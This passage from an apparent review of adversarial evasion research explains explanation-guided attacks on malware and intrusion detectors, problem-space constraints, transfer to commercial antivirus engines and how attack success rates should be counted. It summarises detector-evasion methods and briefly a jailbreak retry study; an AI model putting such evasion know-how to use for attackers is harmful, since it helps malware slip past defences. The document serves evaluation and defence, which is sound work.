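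The spoofing rates include 66 samples, out of 240, that the detector had labelled harmless before any attack. If those stayed harmless, the guided attack succeeded on about 90% of the samples the detector had originally caught, and HopSkipJump succeeded on all of them. The paper's table of verdicts after the guided attack shows 205 evasions out of 240, or 85%, apparently for a smaller shift. HopSkipJump was more successful, but it changed many features, while the guided attack changed only one. HopSkipJump is designed to keep the total change small, not the number of changed features, so the comparison doesn't show how few features a standard attack would need if it were designed to limit them.

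The explanations may also have contributed little to the choice of feature. Siqueira and colleagues ranked the features by explaining only the malicious samples that the detector had missed, which were just two of the 196 samples with altered data. Of the three top-ranked features for that type of intrusion, two nearly eliminated detection when changed, while the third had no effect at any size of change they tried. They selected the final feature partly by looking at plots and testing the candidates. With about 40 features, an attacker could have tested each one directly.

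### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Explanations help most when a detector relies on a few features and the attacker can change only one or two. They help less when many changes would work, since a random attack soon finds one. They also help less when the attacker can change every feature slightly, because the attacker doesn't need to choose features and a gradient attack already computes which direction to change each one.

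To measure how much an explanation helps, researchers should run the explanation-guided attack and the random or standard one on the same inputs, with the same list of changeable features. Both attacks should also use the same number of changed features, size of changes and rule for choosing new values. If their budgets are in different units, as with FGSM and SHAP on images, researchers can measure the number of altered pixels, the largest change and the total squared change for both. They can then compare success rates at several levels of each measure, because the attack that succeeds more often may depend on the measure used.

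An attack's query count should include the queries used to compute the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 queries for one LIME explanation. With that many, an attacker could try 83 values for each of the 60 numbers in Mangiacapre's intrusion detector. For an attacker who can only query the detector, that search might well be more useful than the explanation. An attacker with access to the internals can use DeepSHAP or integrated gradients with much less computation, but the resulting attack should also be compared with gradient attacks.

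Researchers also need to repeat the random attack and average the results, since a single run may be lucky. They shouldn't count an input as a success whenever at least one run evades the detector, unless the guided attack gets as many attempts. Three independent runs that each evade the detector on 30% of inputs would together evade it on 66%, because the detector would catch only 34% (0.7³) all three times.

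Even then, beating random choice only shows that the attributions contain some information about what the detector relies on. A simpler ranking, such as one based on deleting each feature in turn, might be just as informative, but neither Mangiacapre and colleagues nor Mohammadi and colleagues made that comparison.

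## Do evasions carry over to working files, real traffic and other detectors?

Changing the numbers that a malware or intrusion detector reads doesn't produce a program or network traffic, whereas changing the words of a text or the pixels of an image produces another text or image. Wheeler and colleagues, for example, altered lists of function calls without building programs that make those calls, which a real attacker would have to do.

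In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the set of actual objects, such as programs, PDFs or images, the problem space. A function φ turns each object *z* into a list of numbers *x* = φ(*z*), its feature vector, which belongs to the feature space. For software, φ usually can't be run backwards, because many programs can share one vector and some vectors match no program. An example of the latter is a vector recording both that a program imports no functions and that it imports a function for deleting files.

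Images are an easier case because an attacker can set each pixel independently. If a neural network computes its own features from the pixels, the attacker can also follow the gradient from the score back to the pixels. With programs, the attacker has to search for edits that change the feature vector approximately as intended.

### Conditions for a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues argue that anyone who designs such an attack should state four conditions in advance:

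| Condition | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The changes the attacker can make | Adding code to an app but not removing any |
| Preserved semantics | The behaviour that must stay the same | The same output for the same test input |
| Plausibility | What must look genuine to a person | Source code that still looks hand-written |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The clean-up steps the change must survive | A tool that deletes code that never runs |

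No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers have to rely on tests. A claim that altered malware "still works" is therefore only as reliable as those tests. Checking plausibility is even harder to automate and may need human judges.

The preprocessing condition rules out some easy successes. An earlier attack on an Android detector only added entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions. These entries did not affect the app's behaviour, but Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a defender could find and strip permissions that the app never uses. They also mention an attack on PDF detectors which revealed that one relied heavily on whether a file contained fonts. Such an attack exposes a real weakness, but the defender can fix it easily.

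Meeting the conditions usually changes more of the feature vector than the attacker intended. To add a function call, for instance, the attacker may also have to add its parameters and the libraries it depends on. Pierazzi and colleagues call these additional changes side-effect features and write them as η. If δ is the intended change and *T* the edit to the program, then

φ(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + δ + η.

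Suppose a detector flags files that score 0.5 or more, and a malicious file scores 0.80. In the feature space, the attacker finds a change that lowers the score to 0.45. Making that change in the program brings in a library that adds 0.10, so the rebuilt file scores 0.55 and the detector still flags it. If the attacker had aimed for 0.30, the same side effect would have left the score at 0.40. Side effects don't follow the gradient, so they can also lower the score, but not below the lowest score that the feature-space rules allow.

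Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack on an object exists only if some permitted change to its feature vector evades the detector. Such a change doesn't always guarantee a real attack, but it does if the attacker can turn every permitted vector into a valid object, as with image pixels.

A proof that no permitted vector evades the detector would therefore also rule out real attacks, but only if it covered every vector an attacker can reach. A small perturbation budget may not cover them all. Limiting the number of changed features makes sense for an image that has to look the same, but an attacker can add a great deal to a program without changing what it does. For this reason, the researchers consider such limits less relevant in the problem space.

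They tested the framework by attacking Drebin and a hardened version of it that spreads its weights over more features. Using a dataset of 170,000 Android apps, they automatically produced thousands of altered malicious apps, in a few minutes each on average, and evaded both detectors. They only added code, taken from harmless apps, to avoid disturbing the malicious behaviour. The attack assumed full knowledge of the detector, including its weights.

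### Altered malware that researchers rebuilt

Rosenberg and colleagues attacked a detector trained on EMBER, a public dataset that describes each of a million Windows programs with 2,381 numbers. The detector, a set of 100 decision trees, had an accuracy of 97.57% and a false positive rate of about 1%. They assumed that the attacker couldn't see inside the detector but could submit files and read the verdicts. They trained a neural network as a substitute and used attributions computed on it to rank the features. They edited the top-ranked features that they considered safe to change until the real detector labelled the file harmless.

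They repeated the experiment with less and less knowledge. At first, the substitute and the target had the same training files and features. Then they had different training files. Finally, each also read its own random half of the features, so that they had only 32% of the 2,381 in common. The table gives the share of detected malware that evaded the target:

| How the attack ranked features | Same files and features | Different files | Different files and features |
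|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 37.66% | 35.06% | 34.42% |
| Integrated gradients | 37.71% | 34.63% | 34.19% |
| At random | 36.36% | 11.54% | 0.11% |

When the attacker knew the most, the explanations added little more than one percentage point. Two other explanation methods gave almost the same result, 37.7%. This suggests that the small number of safe edits limited the attack, rather than how it ranked them.

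With different training files and features, random ranking almost never worked, and Rosenberg and colleagues take this as proof of how valuable explanations are to a realistic attacker. But the size of the drop is hard to explain. A random ranking doesn't depend on the training files, yet its success fell from 36% to 12% when only those files changed. If every attack could try all the safe edits, their order should have little effect on the final success rate. The attack must have stopped before trying them all, but the paper gives no limit on the number of edits.

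The number of files behind the success rates is also uncertain. The researchers report attacking 97,570 files, which they say is all the malware in the test set that the detector had caught. That is exactly 97.57% of 100,000, but they also say the test set had 200,000 malicious files. If the success rates are right, the detector would still catch about 60% of all malware under the strongest attack, down from about 96%.

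Rosenberg and colleagues describe their altered files as runnable malware, on the grounds that they changed only parts of a file that don't affect how it runs, or added data that the program never uses. This is reasonable, and Pierazzi and colleagues accept that an attack can preserve behaviour by construction. But Rosenberg and colleagues don't report running the altered files to compare their behaviour with that of the originals.

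They also report that a successful attack modified only about 3.5 features on average. This seems to be a count of deliberate edits. Some edits added several hundred kilobytes of data, which would shift many of the 512 numbers that describe the file's bytes and the 96 that describe its printable characters. Pierazzi and colleagues call such shifts side effects, and a tool that looks for unusual files might detect them even if the detector doesn't.

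Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks*, used the same 2,381 features on a different collection of Windows files. They cite earlier work that found only 17 of these features can be changed without breaking a program. An attacker who can change all 2,381 in feature space therefore has far more freedom than one who must modify a real file. Even so, changing features from this small set sharply reduced the detection rates of three of their four Windows detectors. The attack was less effective against the fourth, a neural network. The researchers suggest that the rebuilding step may be the reason, because most of the features are correlated and changing one also changes others.

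Attackers have more room with Android apps. In *EAGLE* (2023), Shu and Yan used LIME to find which features led a detector to flag an app, then altered the app to raise or lower those features' values. They covered four kinds of features: permissions, short sequences of machine instructions, calls to system functions, and the map of which functions call which. For each kind, they attacked two types of detector, a random forest (many decision trees that vote) and a small neural network, on two datasets with thousands of apps each.

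Shu and Yan report that their attack had high success rates for every combination and consistently did better than two alternatives. Combining detectors that read different kinds of features didn't prevent evasion. When the attacker's copy used the same type of model and the same features as the target, 78.7% to 100% of attacks on these combined detectors succeeded. The attack relies on LIME, so it doesn't need the weights that Pierazzi and colleagues used.

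Shu and Yan call the success rates that Rosenberg and colleagues report, all below 38%, poor by comparison. But the two papers can't be used to rank the attacks, because the file formats, features and detectors all differ. An attack on Windows files that can make only a few safe edits may be as well designed as one on Android apps that succeeds twice as often.

### Repairing attacked network traffic

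Intrusion detectors often use summaries of a network flow, such as its duration and its maximum, average and minimum packet lengths. These values constrain one another, so an attack that changes each one separately may produce an impossible combination, such as an average packet length greater than the maximum.

El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, measured how much of an attack's success survives when such contradictions are removed. They attacked a neural network on four public intrusion datasets with FGSM and PGD, the two gradient attacks described earlier, and then ran each altered flow through a repair program. The program enforces four kinds of rules:

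| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Allowed values | Durations and packet counts can't be negative |
| Order | The longest packet is at least as long as the average one |
| Protocol | A flow that doesn't use TCP has no TCP flags |
| Calculated fields | The range of packet lengths equals the longest minus the shortest |

The researchers scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1. With changes of up to 0.1 per feature, the average success rates over the four datasets were:

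| Attack | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 63.7% | 51.5% |
| PGD | 74.6% | 58.8% |

At this budget, about four fifths of the success remained after repair, so most of these evasions didn't depend on breaking the rules. Skipping the repair would still have overstated the success rate by 12 to 16 percentage points. Averaged over all the budgets tested, repair reduced the success of FGSM by 9.7% and that of PGD by 14.9%.

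El-Mahmoud and colleagues count every input that the network labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, so these rates may include harmless flows that it now flags as well as malicious traffic that passes as harmless. The attacks used gradients rather than explanations, so the size of the reduction might differ for an attack that changes only a few features.

The evasion rates after repair could underestimate or overestimate real evasion. The attacks ignored the rules until the end, and the repair may have undone some of the changes that helped evade the detector. An attacker who searched only among flows that obey the rules could evade it more often. El-Mahmoud and colleagues describe such an attack but leave it for future work.

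A flow can obey all the declared rules without matching any real traffic. The researchers distinguish three levels of validity: the flow satisfies the declared rules, it also resembles flows seen in practice, or an actual packet recording produces exactly its feature values. They enforced only the rules and did not rebuild any traffic. The unrestricted attack could also alter every feature, including any that depend on the other computer's replies. An attacker can delay their own packets but usually can't choose how quickly a victim's server answers, and consistency rules don't capture that limit.

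The same problem affects explanations, because LIME and SHAP replace some of an input's features, which may produce impossible flows. El-Mahmoud and colleagues proved that if an explanation method queries only valid inputs, two detectors that respond identically to those queries receive identical attributions. If it also queries impossible inputs, the attributions may differ even though the detectors agree on every possible flow. An attacker restricted to valid traffic could then waste changes on features that matter only in impossible flows.

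To see whether this matters in practice, the researchers built a version of LIME that repairs its queries and compared it with ordinary LIME on three types of detector and four datasets. For each version, they computed the correlation between a feature's attribution and how far the detector's score fell when they replaced the feature with its average. Repairing the queries changed the sign of this correlation in 5 of the 12 comparisons, but it didn't consistently improve the ranking of features. The average correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.49 for random forests but fell from 0.28 to −0.07 for neural networks. The test isn't neutral, because replacing a feature with its average can also break the rules.

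### Attacking without access to the internals

An attacker who can't see inside a detector can work on a substitute model and hope that the results carry over. In the experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues, this required the two models to rank features similarly. The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of features the same way and −1 if they order every pair oppositely. For SHAP, tau was 0.99 when the models shared training files and features, 0.89 when only the files differed, and 0.68 when both differed. A version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking fell only to 0.93, so the models agreed best on the features that the attack was most likely to use.

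(The paper gives similar figures for integrated gradients, but it doesn't explain how the researchers applied that method to the target. Decision trees have no useful gradients, because their output changes only in jumps.)

The guided attack's success rate fell by only three to four percentage points when it lost access to the target's training files and about a third of its features. But Rosenberg and colleagues let the attack check the target's verdict and continue until the file got through, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could succeed without contacting the target. They don't report how many queries this took, and they name reducing that number as a goal for future work.

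Transfer is a stricter test, because the attacker finishes the altered file before the target sees it. Sun and colleagues studied it with a score they call Accrued Malicious Magnitude (AMM), which ranks features once for a whole dataset:

AMMᵢ = (largest SHAP value of feature *i* − smallest) × (number of files in which its SHAP value is above average).

If a feature's SHAP values range from −0.3 to +0.1 and are above average in 6,000 files, its AMM is 0.4 × 6,000 = 2,400. A feature ranks high if it can change the score a lot and if changing it could move many files' scores towards harmless.

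Sun and colleagues trained Android detectors on Drebin's features, with 5,560 malicious and 5,560 harmless apps, and altered up to 75 features in each malicious app. Their attack based on SHAP values, AMM, reduced the detection rate of LightGBM, a detector made of decision trees, from 96.87% to 14.36%. A simpler attack, which used features that were common in one class and rare in the other, reduced it only to 76.88%. The simpler attack was highly effective against the other three detectors, although AMM still did better. Counting the features took about 10 seconds, while computing the SHAP values took about six hours.

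The researchers then tested apps altered against one detector on two others, using LightGBM, a random forest and a support vector machine (SVM) that computes a weighted sum of the features. Attacks generally transferred better when the two detectors had more high-AMM features in common. For example, apps altered against LightGBM transferred better to the SVM than to the random forest, and the SVM shared more high-AMM features with LightGBM. Transfer was weakest from the SVM to the random forest, which still caught 83.75% of the altered apps.

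Overlap is a plausible explanation, since a change can only affect a detector that uses the changed feature. But the evidence is thin, because three detectors give only six combinations of source and target. Sun and colleagues also had to explain one exception by noting that 26 of the 75 selected features couldn't be altered. The SVM missed every altered app, whichever detector the attack was made against, which looks as much like a weakness of the SVM as an effect of overlap.

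One of their examples supports this. LightGBM still flagged a malicious app after the attack had selected 75 features, and labelled it harmless only when the number rose to 290. The SVM labelled the same app harmless after 13 to 16 changes, even though the researchers had selected them using LightGBM. An attack made against a detector that is hard to evade may therefore transfer easily to a weaker one, because it makes far more changes than the weaker one requires.

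This may also help explain a difference that Shu and Yan found. Apps altered to evade a random forest also evaded the corresponding neural network 66.3% of the time on average. In the other direction, the average was only 8.38%. Shu and Yan's search stops when it finds an app that evades the detector under attack. If the neural networks were easier to evade, the apps altered to evade them may have changed too little to evade a random forest.

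The 8.38% doesn't show that the random forests are robust, because direct attacks on them had high success rates. An evaluator who only tested apps made against the neural networks would have missed that weakness. The same caution applies to Eddoubi and colleagues' image detectors, where attacks transferred mainly within a design family.

### Commercial antivirus engines

Sun and colleagues also submitted their altered apps to 60 antivirus engines through VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many engines at once. They knew nothing about how these engines work. On average, the number that flagged an app was:

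| Version of the app | Engines that flagged it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Original malware | 33.69 |
| Altered using the simple counts | 27.35 |
| Altered using AMM | 23.31 |

The paper reports that the attack bypassed an average of 36.69 of the 60 engines, but 26.31 of those had already missed the original malware. The attack itself reduced detections by 10.38, or about 31% of the engines that had flagged the original. The simple counts alone reduced detections by 6.34, so about three fifths of the effect didn't require an explanation method.

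Rebuilding the apps may explain part of the effect, whatever features were added. Some engines recognise known files by their exact contents, and any change to an app, even taking it apart and putting it back together, could defeat that kind of check. Sun and colleagues don't report how many engines flagged apps that they had rebuilt without adding anything, so we can't tell how much of the drop of 6.34 came from the added features. The further drop of about four engines with AMM is better evidence that the explanations helped, because the researchers rebuilt the apps in both cases.

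The effect also varied widely between engines. The researchers excluded 10 engines that had caught less than half of the original malware. Of the rest, the AMM attack didn't affect 5, but it lowered the detection rates of some others by more than 60 percentage points. The average of 10.38 is therefore a poor guide to the effect on any one product. The tests also don't show that the engines relied on the same features as the detectors that guided the attack, because nobody could compute AMM for the engines.

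To keep the malware working, Sun and colleagues made changes that never run. They argue that this guarantees the same behaviour, but their paper reports no test of it. The design also does badly on the preprocessing condition because a tool that removes unreachable code could undo many of the changes. The researchers note that a detector that monitors the program as it runs would still detect the malicious behaviour.

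A defender can also update the detector after the attacker has altered the files. When Sun and colleagues retrained LightGBM without 220 features that were important to its accuracy, it caught an average of 67.3% of the altered apps, up from less than 15%, but it now caught only 80.56% of unaltered malware. The 67.3% covers only apps altered to evade the old detector. An attacker who computed new explanations for the retrained one might have evaded it more often.

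### What each kind of test can establish

A success rate supports a stronger claim the further the researchers have taken the altered input towards a real object:

| What the researchers produced and checked | What a success supports |
|---|---|
| A changed feature vector | The detector's verdict is sensitive to this change |
| A vector that obeys stated rules | The evasion doesn't depend on breaking those rules |
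| A rebuilt file that nobody ran | An actual file gets past the detector, but it may no longer work |
| A rebuilt file that passed tests of its behaviour | Malware that works, as far as the tests cover, gets past the detector |

An attack's success rate can fall at each step from feature vector to working file. If an attack finds an evading vector for 90% of malicious files, the researchers can build files from 80% of those vectors, and 70% of the built files both work and still evade the detector, then the success rate for working malware is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. An evaluator who reports the 90% should call it a result for feature vectors. But 50% wouldn't be an upper limit on what attackers can do, because another attack might search for working files from the start.

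Feature-space tests are still useful to a developer. They take less work than building and running malware, and they can show that a detector depends on something easy to change. Before working on a defence, the developer would want to check whether a real program or flow can contain that change, since a detector may look fragile only because the test allowed impossible inputs.

Whether the files work and whether the attacker can see the detector's internals are separate questions. A white-box test with working malware supports a claim about an attacker with full access. If files made against a substitute detector also get past a commercial engine, an outsider can evade that engine, at least in the version and setup tested. If those files fail, the result shows only that this set didn't transfer. The outsider might choose a better substitute or, where the operator allows enough queries, run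 LIME on the detector itself.

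## How should attack success be counted for each input?

An attack's success rate is the number of evasions divided by a number of inputs, whether the attack produces changed feature vectors or working files. Researchers can divide by all the malicious inputs, by those the detector flagged before the attack, or by the flagged inputs that the attack could change.

Take the invented test set in which a detector flags 920 of 1,000 malicious files and an attack gets 690 of those past it. Suppose the attack found something to change in only 720 of the 920. The same experiment then has three success rates:

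| Files in the denominator | Calculation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All malicious files | 690 / 1,000 | 69% |
| Malicious files flagged before the attack | 690 / 920 | 75% |
| Flagged files that the attack could change | 690 / 720 | 96% |

All three lead to the same detection rate under attack, as long as the reader uses the matching formula. If *D* is the detection rate before the attack and *c* is the share of flagged files that the attack could change, the detection rate under attack equals

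*D* − success rate over all malicious files

*D* × (1 − success rate over flagged files)

*D* × (1 − *c* × success rate over changeable files).

Here *D* is 92%, *c* is 720/920 (78%), and each line gives 23%. The formulas assume that the detector still misses the 80 files it missed at the start. Someone who mistook the 96% for a share of all flagged files would conclude that the detector still catches only about 4% of the malware.

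The rate over flagged files is usually the best main figure to report, because it measures how many of the detector's correct alarms the attack removes. The rate over changeable files is useful to someone improving the attack, but it leaves out every file that the attack couldn't change, so it can be much higher than the overall rate, as it was for Wheeler and colleagues. The rate over all malicious files can't be higher than the detection rate, so a detector that misses nearly everything looks hard to evade.

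Some evaluators might also count the 80 files that the detector missed from the start, which gives 770 out of 1,000, or 77%. That is the share of malware that gets through, but the attack didn't cause all of it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list three definitions of an adversarial example that treat such files differently:

| Definition | The altered input counts if its label | A file missed from the start | A file that the change made harmless |
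|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | differs from the original input's label | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Corrupted instance | is wrong for the original input | Counts | Counts |
| Error region | is wrong for the altered input | Counts | Doesn't count |

The last two columns assume that the detector labels the altered file harmless. The last column also assumes that the detector flagged the file before the attack. The researchers note that the definitions are nearly the same if the classifier is very accurate and the changes are too small to affect the correct label. Edits to malware can change its correct label, because they may stop it from working.

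### Several attacks and repeated tries

Suppose a detector flags ten malicious inputs and researchers run three attacks on each, all with the same budget. The first attack succeeds on inputs 1–4, the second on 3–6 and the third on 5–8. Each has a success rate of 40%, so the average is also 40%. But at least one attack succeeds on eight of the ten inputs, or 80%.

The 40% applies to an attacker who picks one of the three attacks and has a single chance. The 80% applies to an attacker who has a copy of the detector, tries all three attacks on it and sends only a version that works. A developer who wants to know how many inputs are vulnerable also needs the 80%, which means that at most 20% of the flagged inputs are robust within the budget. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image classifiers, likewise counts an image as robust only if every attack in the set fails.

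Neither figure applies to an attacker who has to experiment on the live detector. No input evades the detector under all three attacks, so if an attacker sent all three versions of an input, the detector would flag at least one.

Nobody can calculate the 80% from the three success rates alone. Three attacks that each succeed on four inputs might all succeed on the same four, or they might together succeed on all ten. Researchers therefore need a record for each input, with its score and verdict before the attack and whether the attack could change the input. For each attack and each run, the record should also contain the new verdict, the size of the change and the number of queries. Anyone with these records can calculate the success rate with a different denominator or group of attacks without repeating the experiment.

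A random attack gets a new chance every time it runs. If one try gets input *i* past the detector with probability *q*ᵢ, and the tries are independent, the expected share of inputs evaded at least once in *k* tries is

the average over all inputs of 1 − (1 − *q*ᵢ)ᵏ.

The share of inputs on which at least one of several tries succeeds can't be calculated from the average of the *q*ᵢ. Two detectors can both have an average of 40% and still differ over five tries. If every input has a 40% chance of getting through on each try, five independent tries succeed on 92% of inputs (1 − 0.6⁵). If 40% of inputs always get through and the rest never do, five tries succeed on only 40%.

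*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports an example from jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries to make a language model answer a harmful request. The researchers varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's replies are. The average success rate for a single try changed little except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied. An attacker's gain from retrying may therefore change even when the single-try average doesn't.

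To estimate success after *k* tries, researchers can run the attack *r* times on each input and count the successes, *s*. The chance that *k* runs picked at random from those *r* include at least one success is 1 − C(*r* − *s*, *k*) / C(*r*, *k*). They then average this chance over the inputs. For an input with three successes in ten runs, the estimate for three tries is 71%.

### Success at different budgets

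The same detector can look robust or helpless depending on the budget at which attack success is measured. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Zhao and Hassan, 2026) avoids this problem by reporting success at five budgets, along with the number of malicious inputs each detector originally flagged.

Graph-based intrusion detectors treat the computers in a network as points and the connections between them as edges, and give each edge a score. The attack adds harmless-looking connections from a machine that the attacker already controls, so that the detector no longer flags the malicious edge. It uses the detector's gradients, not explanations, to choose which connections to add. Zhao and Hassan attacked three detectors on four datasets:

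| Detector and dataset | Malicious edges | Flagged before the attack | 2 added | 5 added | 10 added | 20 added | 50 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus, LANL | 440 | 352 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Euler, LANL | 466 | 407 | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGRNN, LANL | 428 | 371 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Argus, OpTC | 1,080 | 1,053 | 14.2% | 52.4% | 97.7% | 100% | 100% |
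| Euler, OpTC | 1,080 | 1,059 | 31.7% | 66.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGRNN, OpTC | 96 | 96 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 62.5% | 89.6% | 93.8% |
| Argus, CI-2017 | 215 | 145 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGRNN, CI-2017 | 119 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Euler, CI-2017 | 76 | 0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| All three, Campus | 355 each | 0 | – | – | – | – | – |

The percentages are shares of the flagged edges. An evaluator who tested only two added connections might have called the OpTC detectors fairly robust, but with 20, the attack hid at least 89.6% of the edges each detector had flagged. A few extra connections are easy to hide among millions of events, but choosing them this well requires access to the detector's internals.

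The dashes mark cases where the detector flagged no malicious edges, so the attack had nothing to evade. Writing 0% there would suggest that the detector had withstood the attack. On CI-2017, VGRNN flagged only three of the 119 malicious edges, and the attack succeeded on all three, a rate of 100%. Dividing by all 119 instead gives 2.5%, which makes the detector look robust, but the figure is low only because the detector had already missed the other 116.

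Zhao and Hassan also left out edges for which the attack could find no connection to add. For VGRNN on OpTC, they dropped 126 edges and kept 96. With 50 added connections, the attack hid 90 of the 96, or about 94%. If the detector had also flagged all 126 dropped edges, the success rate over all flagged edges would have been 90 out of 222, or about 41%. Readers can calculate this range because Zhao and Hassan report how many edges they dropped.

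A table or curve of success against budget also shows the smallest evading change, which is the least the attack had to change in each input to get it past the detector. The success rate at budget *k* is the share of inputs whose smallest evading change is *k* or less. For Argus on OpTC, 14.2% of the flagged edges needed at most two added connections, 38.2% needed three to five, 45.3% needed six to ten and 2.3% needed 11 to 20, so the median was between three and five.

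The attack failed on six of the 96 edges that VGRNN flagged on OpTC, even with 50 added connections. Researchers should record such inputs as needing more than 50, since averaging over only the successes would leave out the hardest cases. The median can still be found easily, because the attack succeeded on only a quarter of the edges with five connections but on more than half with ten.

The smallest change that an attack finds may be larger than the true minimum. Zhao and Hassan could calculate the minimum exactly for GIDS-Lite, a simple detector they built for comparison. In units scaled by each feature's standard deviation, the median minimum was 12.4 on Campus, 3.3 on LANL, 1.9 on OpTC and 1.8 on CI-2017. GIDS-Lite was best at ranking malicious edges above harmless ones on OpTC and CI-2017, the two datasets where it was easiest to evade.

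These figures assume that the attacker can change all 296 features. When Zhao and Hassan allowed changes only to the features that describe earlier contact between the two computers, the median on CI-2017 rose to 7.7. On Campus, 98% of the flagged edges became impossible to hide at any budget. Zhao and Hassan altered feature vectors rather than real traffic.

### Malware families, domains and text types

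An overall success rate depends on which inputs the researchers collected. *Single-Shot Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Against Malware Detectors* (2021) describes MalGPT, an attack that uses a language model to generate a 10 KB change to each malicious file and gets only one try. It evaded the detector on 24.51% of 6,307 files, but the rate varied by category:

| Category | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
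| Virus | 28.38% |
| Dropper (installs other malware) | 27.43% |
| Ransomware | 20.33% |
| Backdoor (gives an outsider access) | 18.86% |

At these rates, the same attack on the same detector would have an overall rate of 27.4% in a collection with nine viruses for every backdoor, and 19.8% in one with nine backdoors for every virus.

The researchers suggest that file size may explain the differences, since 10 KB is a larger share of a small file. If so, the budget wasn't really equal across categories, and plotting success against the change as a share of file size might bring their rates closer together.

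Differences between datasets can be much larger. With 50 added connections, the attack in Zhao and Hassan's study hid every edge that Argus had flagged on LANL but none that it had flagged on CI-2017, so the average of 50% describes neither network. Someone testing a detector of AI-written text should likewise report results for news articles and tweets separately, because a tweet has far fewer words to change.

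### The threshold and the false positive rate

An evaluator can make almost any detector harder to evade by lowering its threshold. The invented nine-feature detector, which flags files with at least five features, loses 6.7% of its detections when an attacker removes one feature. Lowering the threshold to four features cuts the loss to 1.7%. But it also raises the false positive rate from 2.0% to 8.6%, so the apparent gain in robustness comes from flagging more files of every kind.

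A detector that flags everything is never evaded, which partly explains XLM-RoBERTa's low flip rate in the AI-text experiment. On the Campus dataset, Euler flagged no malicious edges in the attack experiment, so there were no detections to evade. In a separate comparison on the same dataset, where Zhao and Hassan used different preprocessing and a different threshold, Euler's false positive rate was 100%.

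GIDS-Lite's results on OpTC come from a threshold at which it flagged 59% of harmless edges. When Zhao and Hassan limited the false positive rate to 1%, it caught no malicious edges. The median smallest change of 1.9 units was therefore measured at a threshold that an operator could hardly use.

Researchers should choose the threshold on separate data before the attack and keep it fixed. Argus and Euler set theirs from a random sample, so Zhao and Hassan repeated the choice with ten samples for each dataset. On Campus, Euler's detection rate varied by 70.4 percentage points, though nothing else changed. Another detector, Pikachu, set its threshold with labelled test data, which an operator wouldn't have in advance. When Zhao and Hassan fixed the threshold on earlier data instead, Pikachu's detection rate on CI-2017 fell by 83.6 points. Differences this large also change which inputs are available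 to attack.

To compare two detectors, an evaluator can set each detector's threshold to give the same false positive rate, such as 1%, and then attack both detectors. Reporting the threshold alone isn't enough, because a score of 0.5 can mean something different for each detector.

### How certain is a success rate?

Changing one packet field got 94 of 100 malicious flows past the intrusion detector of Mangiacapre and colleagues. Another 100 flows would probably have given a slightly different number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate this uncertainty. If *p* is the measured rate, *n* the number of inputs and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

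[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 94 successes out of 100, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 87.5% to 97.2%. For VGRNN on CI-2017, where the attack succeeded on three edges out of three, it runs from 44% to 100%.

The true success rate may also be above zero even when the measured rate is zero. If the true rate is *q*, the probability of no successes in 100 independent inputs is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰. This falls below 5% once *q* exceeds about 3%, so 3% is the 95% upper limit. For the 145 edges on which the attack failed against Argus, the limit is about 2%, and it applies only to that attack.

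These calculations assume independent inputs, but a hundred malicious files from one family may share the same code, and many malicious edges may belong to one intrusion. The interval then understates the true uncertainty.

Comparing two attacks on the same inputs requires a paired test, which uses the inputs on which their results differ. In McNemar's test, *b* is the number of inputs on which only one attack succeeds and *c* the number on which only the other does. The test statistic is

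χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose a guided attack succeeds on 60 of 100 inputs and a random one on 50:

| Both succeed | Only the guided attack | Only the random attack | Neither | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 5 | 35 | 4.05 |
| 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 1.62 |

Both rows have the same totals, but only the top row's result is significant. Without the record for each input, a reader couldn't tell the two cases apart. When the attacks disagree on only a few inputs, an exact binomial test is safer than this approximation.

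Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, used McNemar's test to compare the predictions of four small intrusion detectors on the same inputs. For their attack, they measured the drop in accuracy on 100 randomly sampled test inputs. This drop can include new false alarms as well as missed intrusions.

Comparing two detectors under attack is hard because they may have flagged different inputs before the attack. One solution is to record whether each detector flags each malicious input under attack, including inputs that either detector missed before it, and to pair the results by input. McNemar's test then compares the detection rates an operator would be left with.

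A Wilson interval covers only the choice of inputs. Two other sources of variation need experiments of their own:

| What varies | How to measure it | Claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | An interval, or a test on new inputs | This attack works on other malware of the same kind |
| The attack's random choices | Repeat the attack on the same detector and inputs | The attack's success isn't luck |
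| The trained detector | Retrain with different random seeds and attack each version | This training method produces robust detectors |

Hakim and colleagues retrained each detector with five seeds to see how much its F1 score varied. The results of Le and Cao show that robustness should also be measured across several seeds.

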